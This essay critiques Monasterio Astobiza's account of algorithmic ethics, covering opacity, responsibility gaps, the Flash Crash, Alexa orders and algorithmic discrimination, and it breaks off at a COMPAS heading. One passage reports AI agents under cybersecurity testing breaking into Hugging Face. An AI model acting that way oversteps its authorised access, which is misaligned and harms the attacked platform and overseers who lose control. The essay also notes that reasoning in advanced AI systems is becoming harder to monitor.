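# Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza on algorithmic ethics and governance by algorithms

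## What Monasterio Astobiza means by algorithmic ethics and a society governed by algorithms

Algorithmic ethics (in Spanish *ética algorítmica*) is the branch of applied ethics that studies and audits how data-processing and decision-making algorithms affect people. It typically examines programs that set prices, screen job applicants, grant or refuse credit, or estimate whether a defendant will reoffend. The Spanish philosopher Aníbal Monasterio Astobiza set out his version of it in 2017. He argues that algorithms increasingly govern society, that hardly anyone can see how they reach their results, that they can discriminate, and that the people they harm struggle to find anyone accountable.

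Monasterio Astobiza, who also publishes as Aníbal M. Astobiza, studied philosophy at the University of Deusto and earned a master's degree in social psychology and a doctorate in cognitive science and humanities at the University of the Basque Country. His website, *Aníbal M. Astobiza*, lists postdoctoral stays at the Spanish National Research Council, Oxford's Uehiro Centre for Practical Ethics and Harvard's Center for Bioethics. He now teaches and does research at the University of Granada, where he co-leads CONFIIA. His Springer Nature profile, *Anibal M. Astobiza*, describes it as a project on trust in medical AI among health professionals and patients. His university staff page, *Profesor/investigador EMERGIA*, lists a 2025 paper with Marcos Alonso and Ramón Ortega Lozano that offers a framework for empirical research on trust in AI-mediated healthcare.

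Monasterio Astobiza's *Ética algorítmica* (2017) appeared in number 24 of *Dilemata*, a journal of applied ethics (pp. 185–217). He wrote it during a Basque Government fellowship at the Uehiro Centre, and the journal accepted it on 12 May 2017. The European Union had by then adopted its General Data Protection Regulation, which did not apply until 25 May 2018. Monasterio Astobiza cites the regulation as an example of the strong legislation that societies need, and adds that they also need ethics and culture.

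### What counts as an algorithm

Monasterio Astobiza begins with a definition from Christopher Steiner's book *Automate This* (2012), in which an algorithm is a list of instructions that leads a user directly to a particular answer or result, given the available information. The example is a decision tree that picks one jacket from the user's wardrobe based on the temperature, the wind, the day of the year and whether it is raining. After quoting a more technical definition, he settles on defining an algorithm as software code that processes a limited set of instructions. This working definition is meant to be broad enough to cover driverless cars, online platforms and AI agents.

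Once programmed, the jacket tree easily fits this definition. A person wrote every branch, such as the one that selects the waterproof when it is below ten degrees and raining. The number of branches is limited, and a wearer who dislikes the result can trace it back to the branch responsible.

A trained neural network is a harder case. It has layers of simple units, each of which multiplies its inputs by adjustable numbers called weights, adds up the products and passes the total through a fixed function. Programmers write those operations and the training procedure that adjusts the weights until the outputs match a large stock of examples, but they do not write the weights themselves. A network trained on records of what people wore in different weather might recommend the same jackets as the tree, although no line of its code connects rain with waterproofs.

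Read literally, the definition still covers the network, because the computer executes a finite list of multiplications and additions. But the same code may give the wearer a different jacket when it runs with different weights. The instructions are identical in both cases, so they cannot explain the difference. Finding out why a system treated a person as it did requires looking at the weights and the data behind them, which the definition doesn't mention.

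Monasterio Astobiza knew of such systems and discusses one of them, Tay, a chatbot that Microsoft released on Twitter in 2016. Its algorithm let it learn from users beyond its programmers' supervision and control, and within 24 hours users had it posting Holocaust denial and misogyny. Four years after the article, in *Gobernanza global de la IA*, Monasterio Astobiza (2021) wrote that AI researchers had soon found it better to build models that learn than to have an engineer program them from the start. Yet a footnote in Astobiza's *Arte y algoritmos* (2022) still defines an algorithm as a list of instructions. The main text describes a generative adversarial network, a pair of neural networks in which one produces images and the other is trained to distinguish them from human work. After training on 15,000 paintings, the pair produced a portrait that nobody had written instructions for, and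 it sold at Christie's for $432,500.

He uses the word "algorithm" more loosely than he defines it, and the looser use is more helpful. *Ética algorítmica* counts both a pre-ticked option on a baby-name website and China's social credit system as algorithms. He also insists that algorithms do not exist apart from their programmers' ideas, institutional practices, the available instruments and the social context. If the word is understood this broadly, an audit should cover the code, data and people together, and a trained network is not especially hard to fit under the definition.

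### *Algoritmocracia* and algocracy

Monasterio Astobiza uses *algoritmocracia*, or governance by algorithms, to mean a society's dependence on them. His 2021 article deals with governance *of* AI, which means rules for the technology. He traces the dependence to Wall Street, where traders shouted and gestured on the floor until well into the 1970s. Pioneers such as Thomas Peterffy then introduced algorithms to choose shares, and analysts with degrees in mathematics, physics or engineering replaced those with business degrees. He then turns to daily life, where people deal with algorithms when they shop for trainers online, pick a film on Netflix or a song on Spotify, or apply for a mortgage. In these cases, he writes, the algorithm will make the final decision. He concludes that we can be said to live in an *algoritmocracia*.

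He means this as a criticism. He says algorithms govern our lives "in secret" and reinforce corporate and private interests without democratic deliberation among citizens.

The mortgage example supports the claim that algorithms have the "last word" better than the Netflix example does. Netflix's rankings influence what people watch, but viewers still choose a film or switch off. When a bank's software turns down a mortgage, the applicant has nothing left to choose, so the algorithm has the last word if no bank employee can reverse the result.

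The philosopher John Danaher had already given a very similar word, "algocracy", a narrower and more exact sense. Danaher (2016), in *The Threat of Algocracy*, which Monasterio Astobiza does not cite, defines it as a system of governance that relies on computer-programmed algorithms to collect and organise the data for decisions and to help process and communicate that data. The algorithms thereby structure and constrain how people inside the system deal with one another, with the data and with the wider community. Danaher builds on the sociologist A. Aneesh, for whom prices constrain people in a market, laws and regulations in a bureaucracy, and algorithms in an algocracy. The term is neutral, as "democracy" can be. It does not refer to machines that seize power, and an algocratic system may keep human supervision.

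Danaher argues separately that growing reliance on algocratic systems threatens the legitimacy of public decision-making. He holds that legitimate decision-making must let people take part in it and understand it, and that reliance on these systems limits both participation and understanding.

His example is an Amazon warehouse where an algorithm assigns each incoming item to whatever shelf has room. Books end up next to kitchen appliances, stock turns over faster, and workers need the algorithm to plot their route because no human could keep track of the shelves. Nobody can follow how the arrangement works, although everybody understands its purpose. Danaher fears the same development in public decision-making. He thinks citizens subject to coercive decisions must be able to scrutinise the factors that produce them, not just understand their general purpose.

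This objection would hold even if the software were accurate and treated every group fairly, whereas most of Monasterio Astobiza's complaints would no longer apply, since they concern harm and discrimination. He says that algorithms can threaten democracy but doesn't explain what makes a decision legitimate, so Danaher's argument is better on that point. Monasterio Astobiza's own concept applies more widely, because Danaher deals with public authority, while much of the power that worries Monasterio Astobiza lies with private companies.

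### Why people need algorithms all the same

Monasterio Astobiza still does not reject the technology. He writes that human brains evolved on the African savanna more than 500,000 years ago, in surroundings that offered far less information than the twenty-first century does, and that people's natural capacity to process information is limited. The habit of handing decisions to machines may itself be a symptom of how complex the environment has become. He concludes that "we need algorithms," but adds that this is no reason to accept unethical ones. He thinks it too simple to ask whether technology is good or bad, and prefers to ask, following the media theorist Douglas Rushkoff, whether we want to direct technology or have it direct us.

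The savanna argument makes a good case for help with sorting and searching. It does not show that software should make the final decision on a loan or a prison term, because a person with limited processing power can use a summary and still decide. Monasterio Astobiza later drew a distinction that would have helped him here. *Arte y algoritmos* distinguishes an augmentative use of technology, in which artists use it to express themselves better, from a substitutive use, in which the machine creates without human supervision. Limited human capacity supports the augmentative use of software in decisions, but the substitutive use needs further evidence, for instance that the software decides better than people do.

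Danaher gives some evidence of that kind. He cites research in which algorithmic systems predicted better than human experts in certain fields, and he describes understaffed tax agencies that could search financial records for signs of evasion. He also reports, without endorsing it, Tal Zarsky's argument that automated profiling might protect minorities from officials' implicit biases.

In 2024, the Spanish philosopher Daniel Innerarity also started from complexity, but in government rather than in the individual brain, where Monasterio Astobiza locates it. He argues that public authorities have to identify the interests of an increasingly plural society and deliver services efficiently, and that algorithms greatly increase their capacity to manage large amounts of data and anticipate problems. Innerarity defends algorithms on these grounds but criticises the expectations that come with them,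 above all the promise that government can reduce social life to a manageable degree of complexity. This critique is also relevant to Monasterio Astobiza's argument, because if an algorithm simplifies a complicated world by leaving things out, somebody has to ask what it left out and who is harmed as a result.

### Four branches of ethics

*Ética algorítmica* devotes its third section and part of its fourth to distinguishing the disciplines that might address the ethical questions algorithms raise. Monasterio Astobiza starts from *What is data ethics?* (2016) by Luciano Floridi and Mariarosaria Taddeo, which came out of a workshop at the Alan Turing Institute, the United Kingdom's national centre for data science. As he reports it, they divide the ethical problems of data science into three areas: how people acquire, treat and store data; how AI, machine learning and robots interpret data;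 and what codes of good practice the profession needs. He also adopts their recommendation of a broad framework instead of narrow, case-by-case responses.

He keeps the first two areas and adds two neighbours, which gives four branches:

- Data ethics concerns the handling of data, from collection to storage.
- Algorithmic ethics concerns what happens when an algorithm processes those data in ways that affect people or groups.
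- AI ethics begins, for him, when a system can improve itself or learn without supervision. It aims at safe AI under human control and in line with human values, and his main example is the list of 23 principles that researchers and executives drew up at Asilomar, California, in January 2017.
- Machine ethics, or robot ethics, tries to build moral rules or moral judgement into the machine itself. The other branches act as safeguards from outside.

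The contrast between outside control and built-in morality is clear and worth keeping, but the other distinctions are weaker. Floridi and Taddeo's article uses "data ethics" for both its whole subject and the first part of it, and Monasterio Astobiza uses the Spanish term both ways. He calls data ethics and algorithmic ethics autonomous areas with their own objects and methods, but he does not say how the methods differ. His own comment on the word "data" also weakens the separation. He says data should strictly be called *capta*, from the Latin for "take", because scientists select what they record according to their purposes. But if selective records lead an algorithm to treat a group unfairly, the fault lies in both the data and the decision.

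The distinction between algorithmic ethics and AI ethics causes more trouble. Floridi and Taddeo's second area already includes machine learning, so a border drawn at learning would split that area. "Unsupervised" is also an awkward marker. In computer science it describes learning from unlabelled examples, which has little moral significance, since a program that learned from labelled criminal records can do as much damage as one that found its own patterns. If the border means learning of any kind, most of the systems that now make decisions about people fall under AI ethics, and algorithmic ethics covers only programs that don't learn, such as the jacket tree.

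Machine ethics also overlaps with the other branches, as Monasterio Astobiza acknowledges. In one of the two senses he gives the term, it means only designing robots with ethical aims in mind, and his closing discussion recommends the same approach for technology in general, with monitoring as the fallback. By the end, he describes the main objective of algorithmic ethics as auditing the technological and digital transformation of the world, an objective that covers all four branches. The branches work better as four questions to ask about the same system than as separate fields.

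A literature review from the same period, published by Brent Mittelstadt and co-authors in 2016, avoids these disputes over disciplinary boundaries by classifying problems instead of disciplines. It is available in Spanish as *La ética de los algoritmos* (2022), but Monasterio Astobiza's bibliography does not include it. Mittelstadt and co-authors ask what kinds of ethical issue algorithms raise and how those issues apply to algorithms, and they offer a scheme for organising the discussion. They share one of his central worries, that the gap between how algorithms operate and how well people understand the ethical implications widens as algorithms become more complex and interact with one another. He illustrates this interaction with the story of a television presenter whose sentence about ordering a doll's house set off purchases on viewers' Amazon speakers. His article is more vivid and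 argues for a cause, but the review is more useful for classifying a new case.

### From the 2017 warnings to *Tecnofilosofía*

Monasterio Astobiza has continued to treat the article as his main statement on algorithms. *Gobernanza global de la IA* argues that computational propaganda, biased algorithms and technological unemployment call for international coordination, and refers readers to the article for a detailed analysis. *Arte y algoritmos* cites it for the definition, then argues that machines can make genuine art.

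His book for a general audience, *Tecnofilosofía* (Astobiza 2023), has a very different tone. It opens with a letter to a child about to be born in the age of machines. In it, he welcomes the child to a wonderful though imperfect world, in which people have lived longer, eaten better and suffered less violence since the Industrial Revolution. He writes that there is a moral duty to keep improving human wellbeing, that machines make this possible, and that blocking change, innovation and growth means opposing human wellbeing. The book's larger theme is the *mundo-máquina*, or machine-world, his term for a reality in which lifts, telephones, the internet, human beings and even the universe all count as machines.

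In 2017 Monasterio Astobiza had called algorithms a Pandora's box and warned that automation would make millions of people unemployable. But *Ética algorítmica* had already disclaimed any apocalyptic, technophobic or Luddite intention and said that its author embraced technology, provided it was ethical, so the book does not mark a conversion. The letter omits that condition. Taken literally, its sentence about blocking innovation would make a ban on autonomous weapons an offence against human wellbeing, yet Monasterio Astobiza had called for that ban two years earlier, in an article that also rejected the claim that regulation kills innovation.

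## Opacity and who answers for the harm

In *Ética algorítmica*, Monasterio Astobiza attributes three properties to algorithms in general: universality, opacity and an impact on people's lives. He calls them universal because they are now used in every area of life, from air traffic control and film recommendations to central heating timers. He calls them opaque partly because people do not see them at work, and partly because their layers of code are almost impossible to interpret, correct or improve. He says their impact on people's lives is perhaps the most important property.

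When all three come together, he writes, the result is what the American mathematician Cathy O'Neil calls "weapons of math destruction". O'Neil's 2016 book of that name has a similar list (opacity, scale and damage), but she uses it to single out particular models. His terms are broader, since universality describes algorithms as a whole rather than the number of people one model affects, and an impact can be good. O'Neilgives the statistical models of baseball as a counterexample to her weapons, because they use public data and analysts keep correcting them against results. Monasterio Astobiza gives his three properties to all algorithms, so taken literally, his claim makes the heating timer a weapon too. O'Neil's list would be more useful to an auditor deciding which systems to examine first.

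### The argument from opacity

He never sets out his argument formally, but it has five steps:

1. Algorithms make decisions that matter to people, and some of those decisions are biased or violate rights.
2. Algorithms are opaque.
3. When an opaque algorithm does harm, it is hard to trace the harm, correct it or hold anyone accountable.
4. Because algorithms are everywhere and out of sight, people come to think that they must accept the effects, however bad. He calls this conformity and resignation.
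5. So nobody can apply particular ethical rules to algorithms until these conditions change.

The first step needs little defence, since software that rejects a mortgage application clearly matters to the applicant. The others are more doubtful.

### Three causes of opacity and their remedies

Monasterio Astobiza attributes opacity to complex code and corporate secrecy. Programmers needed 145,000 lines of code to put people on the Moon in 1969, he writes, while Google ran on 2 billion lines in 2015. (The Spanish text has "2 billones", which means 2 trillion, apparently a mistranslation of the English "billion".) Technology companies also usually hide how their systems work so that competitors cannot copy them.

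Google's 2 billion lines of code are weaker evidence of opacity than they seem, because they cover all its services, and nobody has to read the code for Gmail to find out why a search result came first. Finding bugs is a routine part of an engineer's job, yet Monasterio Astobiza also claims that no engineer at a large technology company could find one.

The sociologist Jenna Burrell gave a more useful account in *How the machine "thinks"* (2016). She distinguishes opacity caused by deliberate secrecy, by the public's lack of technical training, and by machine learning itself. A network that recognises handwritten digits, for example, does not rely on the loops and strokes a person would mention, and even a trained engineer with full access may be unable to turn its weights into a reason a person can understand. Monasterio Astobiza uses "complexity" for both this problem and the difficulty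 of reading a long program, though the two have different remedies.

Courts and legislators can deal with secrecy directly. In Austria, a mobile phone operator refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because the credit-rating company Dun & Bradstreet had given the customer a poor automated score. European data protection law entitles such customers to "meaningful information about the logic involved". In February 2025, in case C-203/22, the Court of Justice of the European Union ruled that the company must describe the procedure and principles it actually applied, so that the customer can understand which personal data it used and how. Providing only a formula would not be enough, though telling the customer how different data would have changed the result might help. According to CDBF's *The credit scoring company must not disclose its algorithm*, a summary from a Swiss banking-law centre,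 a company that pleads business secrecy may still have to give the information to a court or authority, which then weighs the competing interests.

Blázquez Ruiz (2022), in *La paradoja de la transparencia en la IA*, had already argued for this kind of explanation. He thinks a transparent company must give its reasons and criteria in understandable terms, but does not necessarily have to reveal its code. His "paradox of transparency" is that companies collect ever more information about their customers, who cannot examine the companies' algorithms.

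Sometimes, though, outsiders do need the code. The Spanish government uses a program called BOSCO to check who qualifies for the *bono social*, a discount on electricity bills for vulnerable households. Civio, a Spanish foundation that campaigns for open government, reported that BOSCO was rejecting eligible applicants and asked for the source code. Spain's Supreme Court, the Tribunal Supremo, found in Civio's favour in *Sentencia núm. 1.119/2025* (11 September 2025). The court described access to public information as a constitutional right that people can enforce against public authorities. This ruling is compatible with the Austrian one, because the Austrian customer wanted a private company to explain one decision, while Civio wanted to check how the state applied the law to everyone.

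Publishing the code works well for BOSCO because programmers wrote its rules, and a specialist can compare each condition in the program with the regulation it is supposed to implement. The same disclosure would reveal much less about a neural network. It is better to test how the network responds to different inputs, study its internal workings, or use a simpler model for decisions that people have a right to understand. This form of opacity is getting worse in the most advanced systems. The UK AI Security Institute reported in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that these systems increasingly solve hard problems without any visible reasoning that a supervisor could check.

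### Whether opaque harm is hard to trace, and whether people accept it

The third step of the argument combines detecting a harm, finding its cause and deciding whom to blame, though an investigator can complete one of these tasks without the next. Opacity hinders detection the least. Reporters at ProPublica, the American investigative newsroom that supplied several of Monasterio Astobiza's examples, found racial disparities in a criminal risk score without seeing its code, by comparing the scores with what happened to the defendants afterwards.

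This method needs results for many people, so it cannot help an applicant who knows only that a bank turned them down. Even when it establishes a disparity, it may not show which design choice produced it. Blázquez Ruiz points out that many people handle the data before a system uses it, which makes its path hard to trace later. So Monasterio Astobiza is right about individual victims and about blame, but wrong if he means that nobody can discover the harm.

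He gives no evidence for the claim about resignation, and in some of the best-known disputes people didn't give up. The Austrian customer went to court over a €10 phone contract, and Civio fought for years to get the BOSCO code. These cases may be exceptions, since those who give up don't leave court records. To test the claim, researchers would have to compare how often people challenge a refusal from a computer with how often they challenge the same refusal from an official.

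The idea is more plausible when applied to the people who make and sell software. In *Accountability in a Computerized Society* (1996), the philosopher Helen Nissenbaum argued that if developers treat bugs as inevitable, the resulting harm begins to look like bad weather, for which nobody has to answer. On this view, accepting bugs as inevitable is convenient for the companies, whatever their customers feel.

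The conclusion that nobody can apply particular ethical rules is too strong even if the earlier steps are true, and Monasterio Astobiza does not keep to it. He says that people can try to apply specific rules once they give up the myth that algorithms are objective and perfectly efficient. The article ends by proposing one such rule, a ban on machines making decisions about people without final human supervision. An inspector who did not understand a bank's software could still check whether its employees review its refusals.

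### The Flash Crash of 6 May 2010

Monasterio Astobiza's most dramatic example of algorithmic harm is the Flash Crash, in which the Dow Jones index of leading American shares fell by almost 1,000 points and recovered most of the loss within minutes. The official account comes from a joint report by the two American market regulators, the Securities and Exchange Commission (SEC) and the Commodity Futures Trading Commission (CFTC). Kirilenko, Kyle and colleagues quote it at length in *The Flash Crash*.

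Worries about European debt had already unsettled the markets when, at 2:32 p.m. Eastern time, a mutual fund company began to sell 75,000 E-mini contracts, worth about $4.1 billion. The E-mini is a futures contract whose value follows the S&P 500 share index. The company used a program set to sell at 9% of the previous minute's trading volume, without regard to price or time. As other traders bought the contracts and resold them, volume rose, and the program sold faster. By 2:45 it had sold about 35,000 contracts, and outstanding offers to buy had shrunk to less than 1% of their level that morning.

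At 2:45:28 an automatic safeguard at the Chicago Mercantile Exchange paused trading in the E-mini for five seconds, and its price then stabilised. But many individual shares kept falling. Between 2:40 and 3:00, investors made more than 20,000 trades in over 300 securities at prices at least 60% above or below those of 2:40. Some shares sold for a penny. By 3:08 most prices were close to normal, and the exchanges later cancelled the most extreme trades.

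*Ética algorítmica* gets the outline right but makes two mistakes. It says the pause stopped "the high-frequency trading algorithm", when the exchange had paused all trading in the contract. It also puts the loss at "un trillón" of dollars, which in Spanish is a million times more than the English trillion. The correct figure is about $1 trillion, which the Los Angeles Times' *Trader blamed for 2010 'flash crash' gets no jail for spoofing* (2020) attributes to the authorities. This was a temporary fall in market value, and the market recovered most of it the same afternoon.

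The crash is an awkward example for the argument from opacity, because the program that set it off followed a simple rule: sell 9% of the last minute's volume, whatever the price. The difficulty lay in foreseeing how hundreds of traders and their programs would react to it and to one another. Reconstructing events afterwards was also hard. Gregg Berman, an SEC adviser who worked on the investigation, told an industry conference in *Market Participants and the May 6 Flash Crash* (2010) that his colleagues needed about three months to collect and analyse the share-trading data, because every exchange kept its records differently. He proposed a single audit trail of all orders, which would have helped him more than access to anyone's code.

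In *Crash Cart*, CFTC member Chilton (2010) concluded that "there was no one culprit" for the flash crash, but that does not mean everyone was equally to blame. Waddell & Reed, which sold the contracts, chose a program with no price limit on a day when traders were nervous. FOW's *Regulators focus on S&P 500 futures in 'flash crash' probe* reported the company's defence that its sales made up only about 1% of the day's volume and were not disruptive. Berman's account weakens this defence. He found that the order changed other traders' behaviour over several minutes, so its share of the whole day's trading is a poor measure of its effect.

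The high-frequency traders have a better defence. Kirilenko and colleagues found that these firms did not change their trading pattern when prices fell. All the intermediaries in the study together never held more than 6,000 contracts, far too few to absorb an order for 75,000. Many share traders stopped trading and told Berman's colleagues they did not know whether the prices on their screens were real. It is hard to blame a firm for declining to buy in those conditions, particularly if it had no duty to keep trading. Exchanges and regulators had a duty to organise the market, and within months they began to pause trading in any large company's shares if the price moved 10% in five minutes.

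Navinder Singh Sarao, a trader in the United Kingdom, had acted dishonestly by using a program to place huge sell orders that he meant to cancel, a practice known as spoofing. The CFTC's *Federal Court in Chicago Orders U.K. Resident Navinder Singh Sarao to Pay* (2016) reports that on the day of the crash the program changed its orders more than 81,000 times, and that they made up 20–29% of all sell orders in the E-mini market. Sarao cancelled them at 2:40, just as the steepest fall began, but admitted that they had contributed to the imbalance. He pleaded guilty to spoofing and wire fraud, and a court ordered him to pay more than $38 million. This was six months before *Dilemata* accepted Monasterio Astobiza's article, which doesn't mention Sarao and so makes the crash look more like something that algorithms did by themselves.

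### The Alexa dollhouse orders

In the other, much smaller case, a six-year-old girl in Texas asked her family's Amazon Echo, a speaker with a voice assistant called Alexa, to play dollhouse with her and get her a dollhouse. Amazon sent one, along with four pounds of biscuits. When a San Diego news presenter, Jim Patton, repeated the girl's words on air, Echo speakers in viewers' homes processed them as a command.

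Monasterio Astobiza writes that the viewers' speakers ordered dollhouses. But Hackett (2017), in *Amazon Echo's Alexa Went Dollhouse Crazy*, reports only that "a handful" of people said their speakers had tried to order one, and that Patton did not think any purchase went through. Amazon also offered free returns, according to Leininger (2017), in *TV station in San Diego fields complaints*. So the viewers were inconvenienced but perhaps lost no money.

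The girl is not to blame, since a six-year-old cannot be expected to know that talking to a speaker can place an order. Her parents could have set a four-digit code for orders, if they knew about it. Patton had little reason to expect that his sentence would trigger viewers' speakers, although a presenter who repeated it a week later would have no such excuse. Amazon bears most of the responsibility, because it switched voice purchasing on by default in a device that could not distinguish a parent from a child or a television, and it earned money from the orders. It could easily have prevented the problem by leaving the feature off until customers turned it on.

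Monasterio Astobiza calls the incident a malfunction, but the speakers did what Amazon had designed them to do. Anyone who knows the default setting can see what went wrong, so opacity isn't the obstacle here. He focuses mainly on how connected devices can multiply one error and on who has access to the recordings. He never says who should answer for the orders.

The article as a whole also has no rule for dividing responsibility among a designer, a seller, a user and a regulator, although it reproduces the Asilomar principles, which call designers and builders of advanced AI stakeholders in the moral implications of its use. Monasterio Astobiza's own cases suggest, as a starting point, that those who could foresee a harm and prevent it without undue burden should answer for it first, and more so if they profited from the risk. This rule would quite easily identify Amazon and Sarao as responsible,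 but would rightly leave Waddell & Reed's responsibility open to argument.

### Is there a responsibility gap?

The philosopher Andreas Matthias described a deeper problem in *The responsibility gap* (2004), which Monasterio Astobiza does not cite. Matthias holds that people are responsible for what a machine does only if they have enough control over it, which includes being able to predict its behaviour. A machine that keeps learning after it leaves the factory may act in ways that neither its maker nor its operator could have predicted. If it then does harm, neither of them had enough control to be responsible, and no one can sensibly blame the machine, because it isn't a person. Matthias concludes that society must either give up such machines, which he thinks unrealistic, or face a gap that traditional ideas of responsibility cannot close.

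The Flash Crash shows a different problem, which the political theorist Dennis Thompson named "the problem of many hands" in 1980. Thompson argued that when many officials contribute to a decision, it is hard to say which of them is morally responsible for the outcome. Several people may share the blame, whereas in Matthias's cases nobody is to blame. Monasterio Astobiza's phrase about harm that is hard to attribute covers both problems. Better records and clearer job descriptions can help with the problem of many hands, but not with Matthias's cases, because the makers and operators could not have predicted the harm.

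Some philosophers deny that there is a responsibility gap. Daniel Tigard, in *There Is No Techno-Responsibility Gap* (2021), argues that our practices of holding one another responsible are flexible enough to cope with new technology. Frank Hindriks and Herman Veluwenkamp, in *The risks of autonomous machines* (2023), argue that either the harm was a real accident and nobody deserves blame, or designers, manufacturers or regulators deserve it indirectly, because they allowed the machine to pose too great a risk.

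Microsoft's chatbot Tay learned from Twitter users. Nobody at Microsoft could have predicted its particular insults, but it was easy to foresee that some users would teach it abuse. Microsoft said in its apology that it took full responsibility for not foreseeing this. Hindriks and Veluwenkamp's account fits this case better than Matthias's does, because the company could control the risk even though it could not predict the words. Matthias's argument holds only where nobody could have foreseen even the general type of harm.

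A harder case began in July 2026, when AI agents that OpenAI was testing for their cybersecurity skills broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. California sued OpenAI that November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards (*California sues OpenAI, alleges it endangered the public by building AI without safeguards*, Los Angeles Times, November 2026).

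Monasterio Astobiza also asks whether we should punish a robot that breaks the law independently of its programmer, and leaves the question open. He took up a related subject in *Do people believe that machines have minds and free will?* (2024), an empirical study listed on his Universidad de Granada page. People's beliefs about machines may help predict whom they will blame, but they cannot determine who ought to compensate the victim.

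### Liability without blame

The law can make someone pay without first deciding who was at fault. The European Union's 2024 Product Liability Directive counts software, including AI systems, as a product. Member states have until 9 December 2026 to write it into national law, and it covers products that reach the market after that date. A victim must show that the product was defective and caused the damage, but not that the manufacturer was careless. According to the preamble, a manufacturer who designs a product able to develop unexpected behaviour remains liable for the harm it causes. This closes much of Matthias's responsibility gap for legal purposes.

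The directive also eases the burden of proof that worries Monasterio Astobiza. A court can order a company to disclose relevant evidence. If technical complexity still makes the case excessively difficult to prove, the victim can instead show that a defect or a causal link is likely. The court must then presume it, and the company has to rebut it. An injured person can therefore win without a full explanation of how the system reached its result.

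But the directive covers only death, injury, damage to property, and the loss or corruption of data. It would help a pedestrian hit by a driverless car, but not the investors who lost money in the Flash Crash or a customer charged for an unwanted dollhouse, because it doesn't cover purely financial losses. It doesn't cover discrimination alone either. The European Commission proposed a separate AI Liability Directive in 2022 to make fault-based claims easier to prove, but withdrew it in 2025 after the member states and Parliament failed to agree. A person denied a job or a loan because of a biased program must therefore rely mainly on equality and data protection law.

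## His four kinds of algorithmic discrimination and the dispute over fairness

In *Ética algorítmica*, Monasterio Astobiza argues that algorithms are not neutral because they depend on ideas, practices, instruments and contexts. Programmers have prejudices, often without knowing it, and these end up in the program. Institutions turn the resulting behaviour into routine, engineering tools can favour certain values, and social pressures limit everybody's choices. He concludes that algorithms serve their designers' interests. In 2021 he repeated the claim and added that such algorithms reinforce the prejudices they started from. In *Desigualdad algorítmica*, a journal issue on algorithmic inequality, Colomina Saló, Innerarity and Cantero Gamito (2024) likewise write that AI systems have reproduced existing discrimination.

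But the claim merges three sources of bias that need different remedies. A designer can choose to treat a group worse, and another designer can undo that by changing the code. Training data can introduce old prejudices into a program whose designers have none, and then somebody has to correct the data or the results. The program's goal can also cause bias. A system built to find the cheapest clicks may show a job advert mostly to men, even though nobody asked for that and the records of who clicks are accurate.

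He doesn't define discrimination either. Under the European Union's Racial Equality Directive of 2000, discrimination is direct when someone treats a person less favourably because of racial or ethnic origin, and indirect when an apparently neutral rule puts people of a particular origin at a disadvantage without a good justification. Other EU laws apply similar tests to sex, religion, age and disability. Monasterio Astobiza's four categories (social, economic, access to information and liberty, and abuse of control) include cases that wouldn't count as discrimination under these tests.

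### Baby names, Turkish doctors and glue

His first social case is a French website that suggests names for babies. In May 2017 its form was set by default to favour French names, treat English and Jewish names neutrally, and avoid Arabic names. Somebody chose those settings, so this is bias by design, and it singles out an ethnic group. The harm is small, because parents could change the settings and nobody was refused a service. Monasterio Astobiza thinks such defaults reduce cultural diversity in the long run, but he gives no evidence that this one affected any parent's choice of name.

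Google Translate is a better example of biased data. The Turkish pronoun *o* can mean "he" or "she", so the program had to pick one in English. It made the doctor a man and the nurse a woman. Monasterio Astobiza calls the algorithm sexist, which fairly describes its output but doesn't show that any Google engineer thought women couldn't be doctors. The program had learned from existing text. In *Semantics derived automatically from language corpora contain human-like biases* (2017), Aylin Caliskan, Joanna Bryson and Arvind Narayanan found that how strongly a language model associated an occupation with women correlated closely with the share of women in that occupation in the United States.

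His 2021 article distinguishes statistical bias, the difference between the expected value of an estimate and the true value, from social bias, which reproduces the prejudices of an unjust society. A translation program that guesses "he" for every doctor may be right more often than not and still repeat a stereotype. In December 2018 Google began to offer both a feminine and a masculine translation for Turkish sentences that don't indicate gender. This was better than a more accurate guess, since either translation could be right.

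The economic case comes from ProPublica, which examined how Amazon chose the seller it recommended for each product. For a tube of Loctite glue, Amazon displayed a price without shipping, so the buyer paid more. The ranking treated buyers of every race and sex alike, although Monasterio Astobiza introduces the example with a passage on how markets treat minorities. It misled them, which is a matter for consumer law. If it was unfair to anyone relative to others, it was unfair to rival sellers, because ProPublica found that Amazon left out shipping costs only for its own goods and those of sellers who paid it to handle their deliveries. In 2022 Amazon promised the European Commission that it would treat all sellers equally when choosing the featured offer.

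### Facebook's housing adverts

Facebook let advertisers use "ethnic affinity", which Monasterio Astobiza rightly calls a euphemism for race, to choose which users would see a housing advert. Facebook inferred the affinity from what users did on the site, so it could be wrong about a particular person, but a landlord could still use it to keep adverts away from Black users. This is the clearest discrimination among his cases. American law has long forbidden housing adverts that express a racial preference, and the people excluded would never know which adverts they had missed.

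Facebook settled with civil rights groups in 2019 and agreed to limit advertisers' choices by stopping them from targeting housing, job and credit adverts by age, sex or postcode. The same year, Muhammad Ali, Piotr Sapiezynski and colleagues, in *Discrimination through optimization*, bought job adverts and recorded whom Facebook showed them to. Although the adverts were all aimed at the same broad audience, those for lumber jobs reached an audience that was about 90% male, and those for supermarket cashiers one that was about 85% female. Facebook's system was designed to show each advert to people likely to respond, so the bias came from that goal and from past behaviour. In 2022 Facebook's parent company, Meta, settled with the US Justice Department and agreed to change how it delivers housing adverts.

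### China's social credit system

Monasterio Astobiza considers the abuse of control the most extreme kind of discrimination, and his only example is China's social credit system. Relying on press reports, he describes the system, which he calls a digital panopticon, as a plan to give every citizen a score based on online personal data. People with low scores would be unable to travel, borrow money or use public services.

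Later research describes a system that is less unified and much less automated. Rogier Creemers, in *China's Social Credit System* (2018), and Vincent Brussee, in a 2022 report for the German research institute MERICS, found no single national score. The system consists largely of government records and blacklists, many of them about companies. Some cities have tried points schemes for residents, with limited effects. The travel bans are real, but they apply mainly to people whom courts have listed for failing to obey a judgment, such as an order to repay a debt. Officials, rather than a scoring algorithm, decide whom to list.

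A blacklist can be cruel and disproportionate without being discriminatory, if it applies the same rule to everyone. Xinjiang would have been a stronger example for Monasterio Astobiza, because the control there was both abusive and ethnically discriminatory. Human Rights Watch reported in *China's Algorithms of Repression* (2019) that police in the region used a data platform to pick out people, mostly Uyghurs and other Turkic Muslims, for investigation over behaviour as ordinary as avoiding the front door.

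### ProPublica and the COMPAS scores

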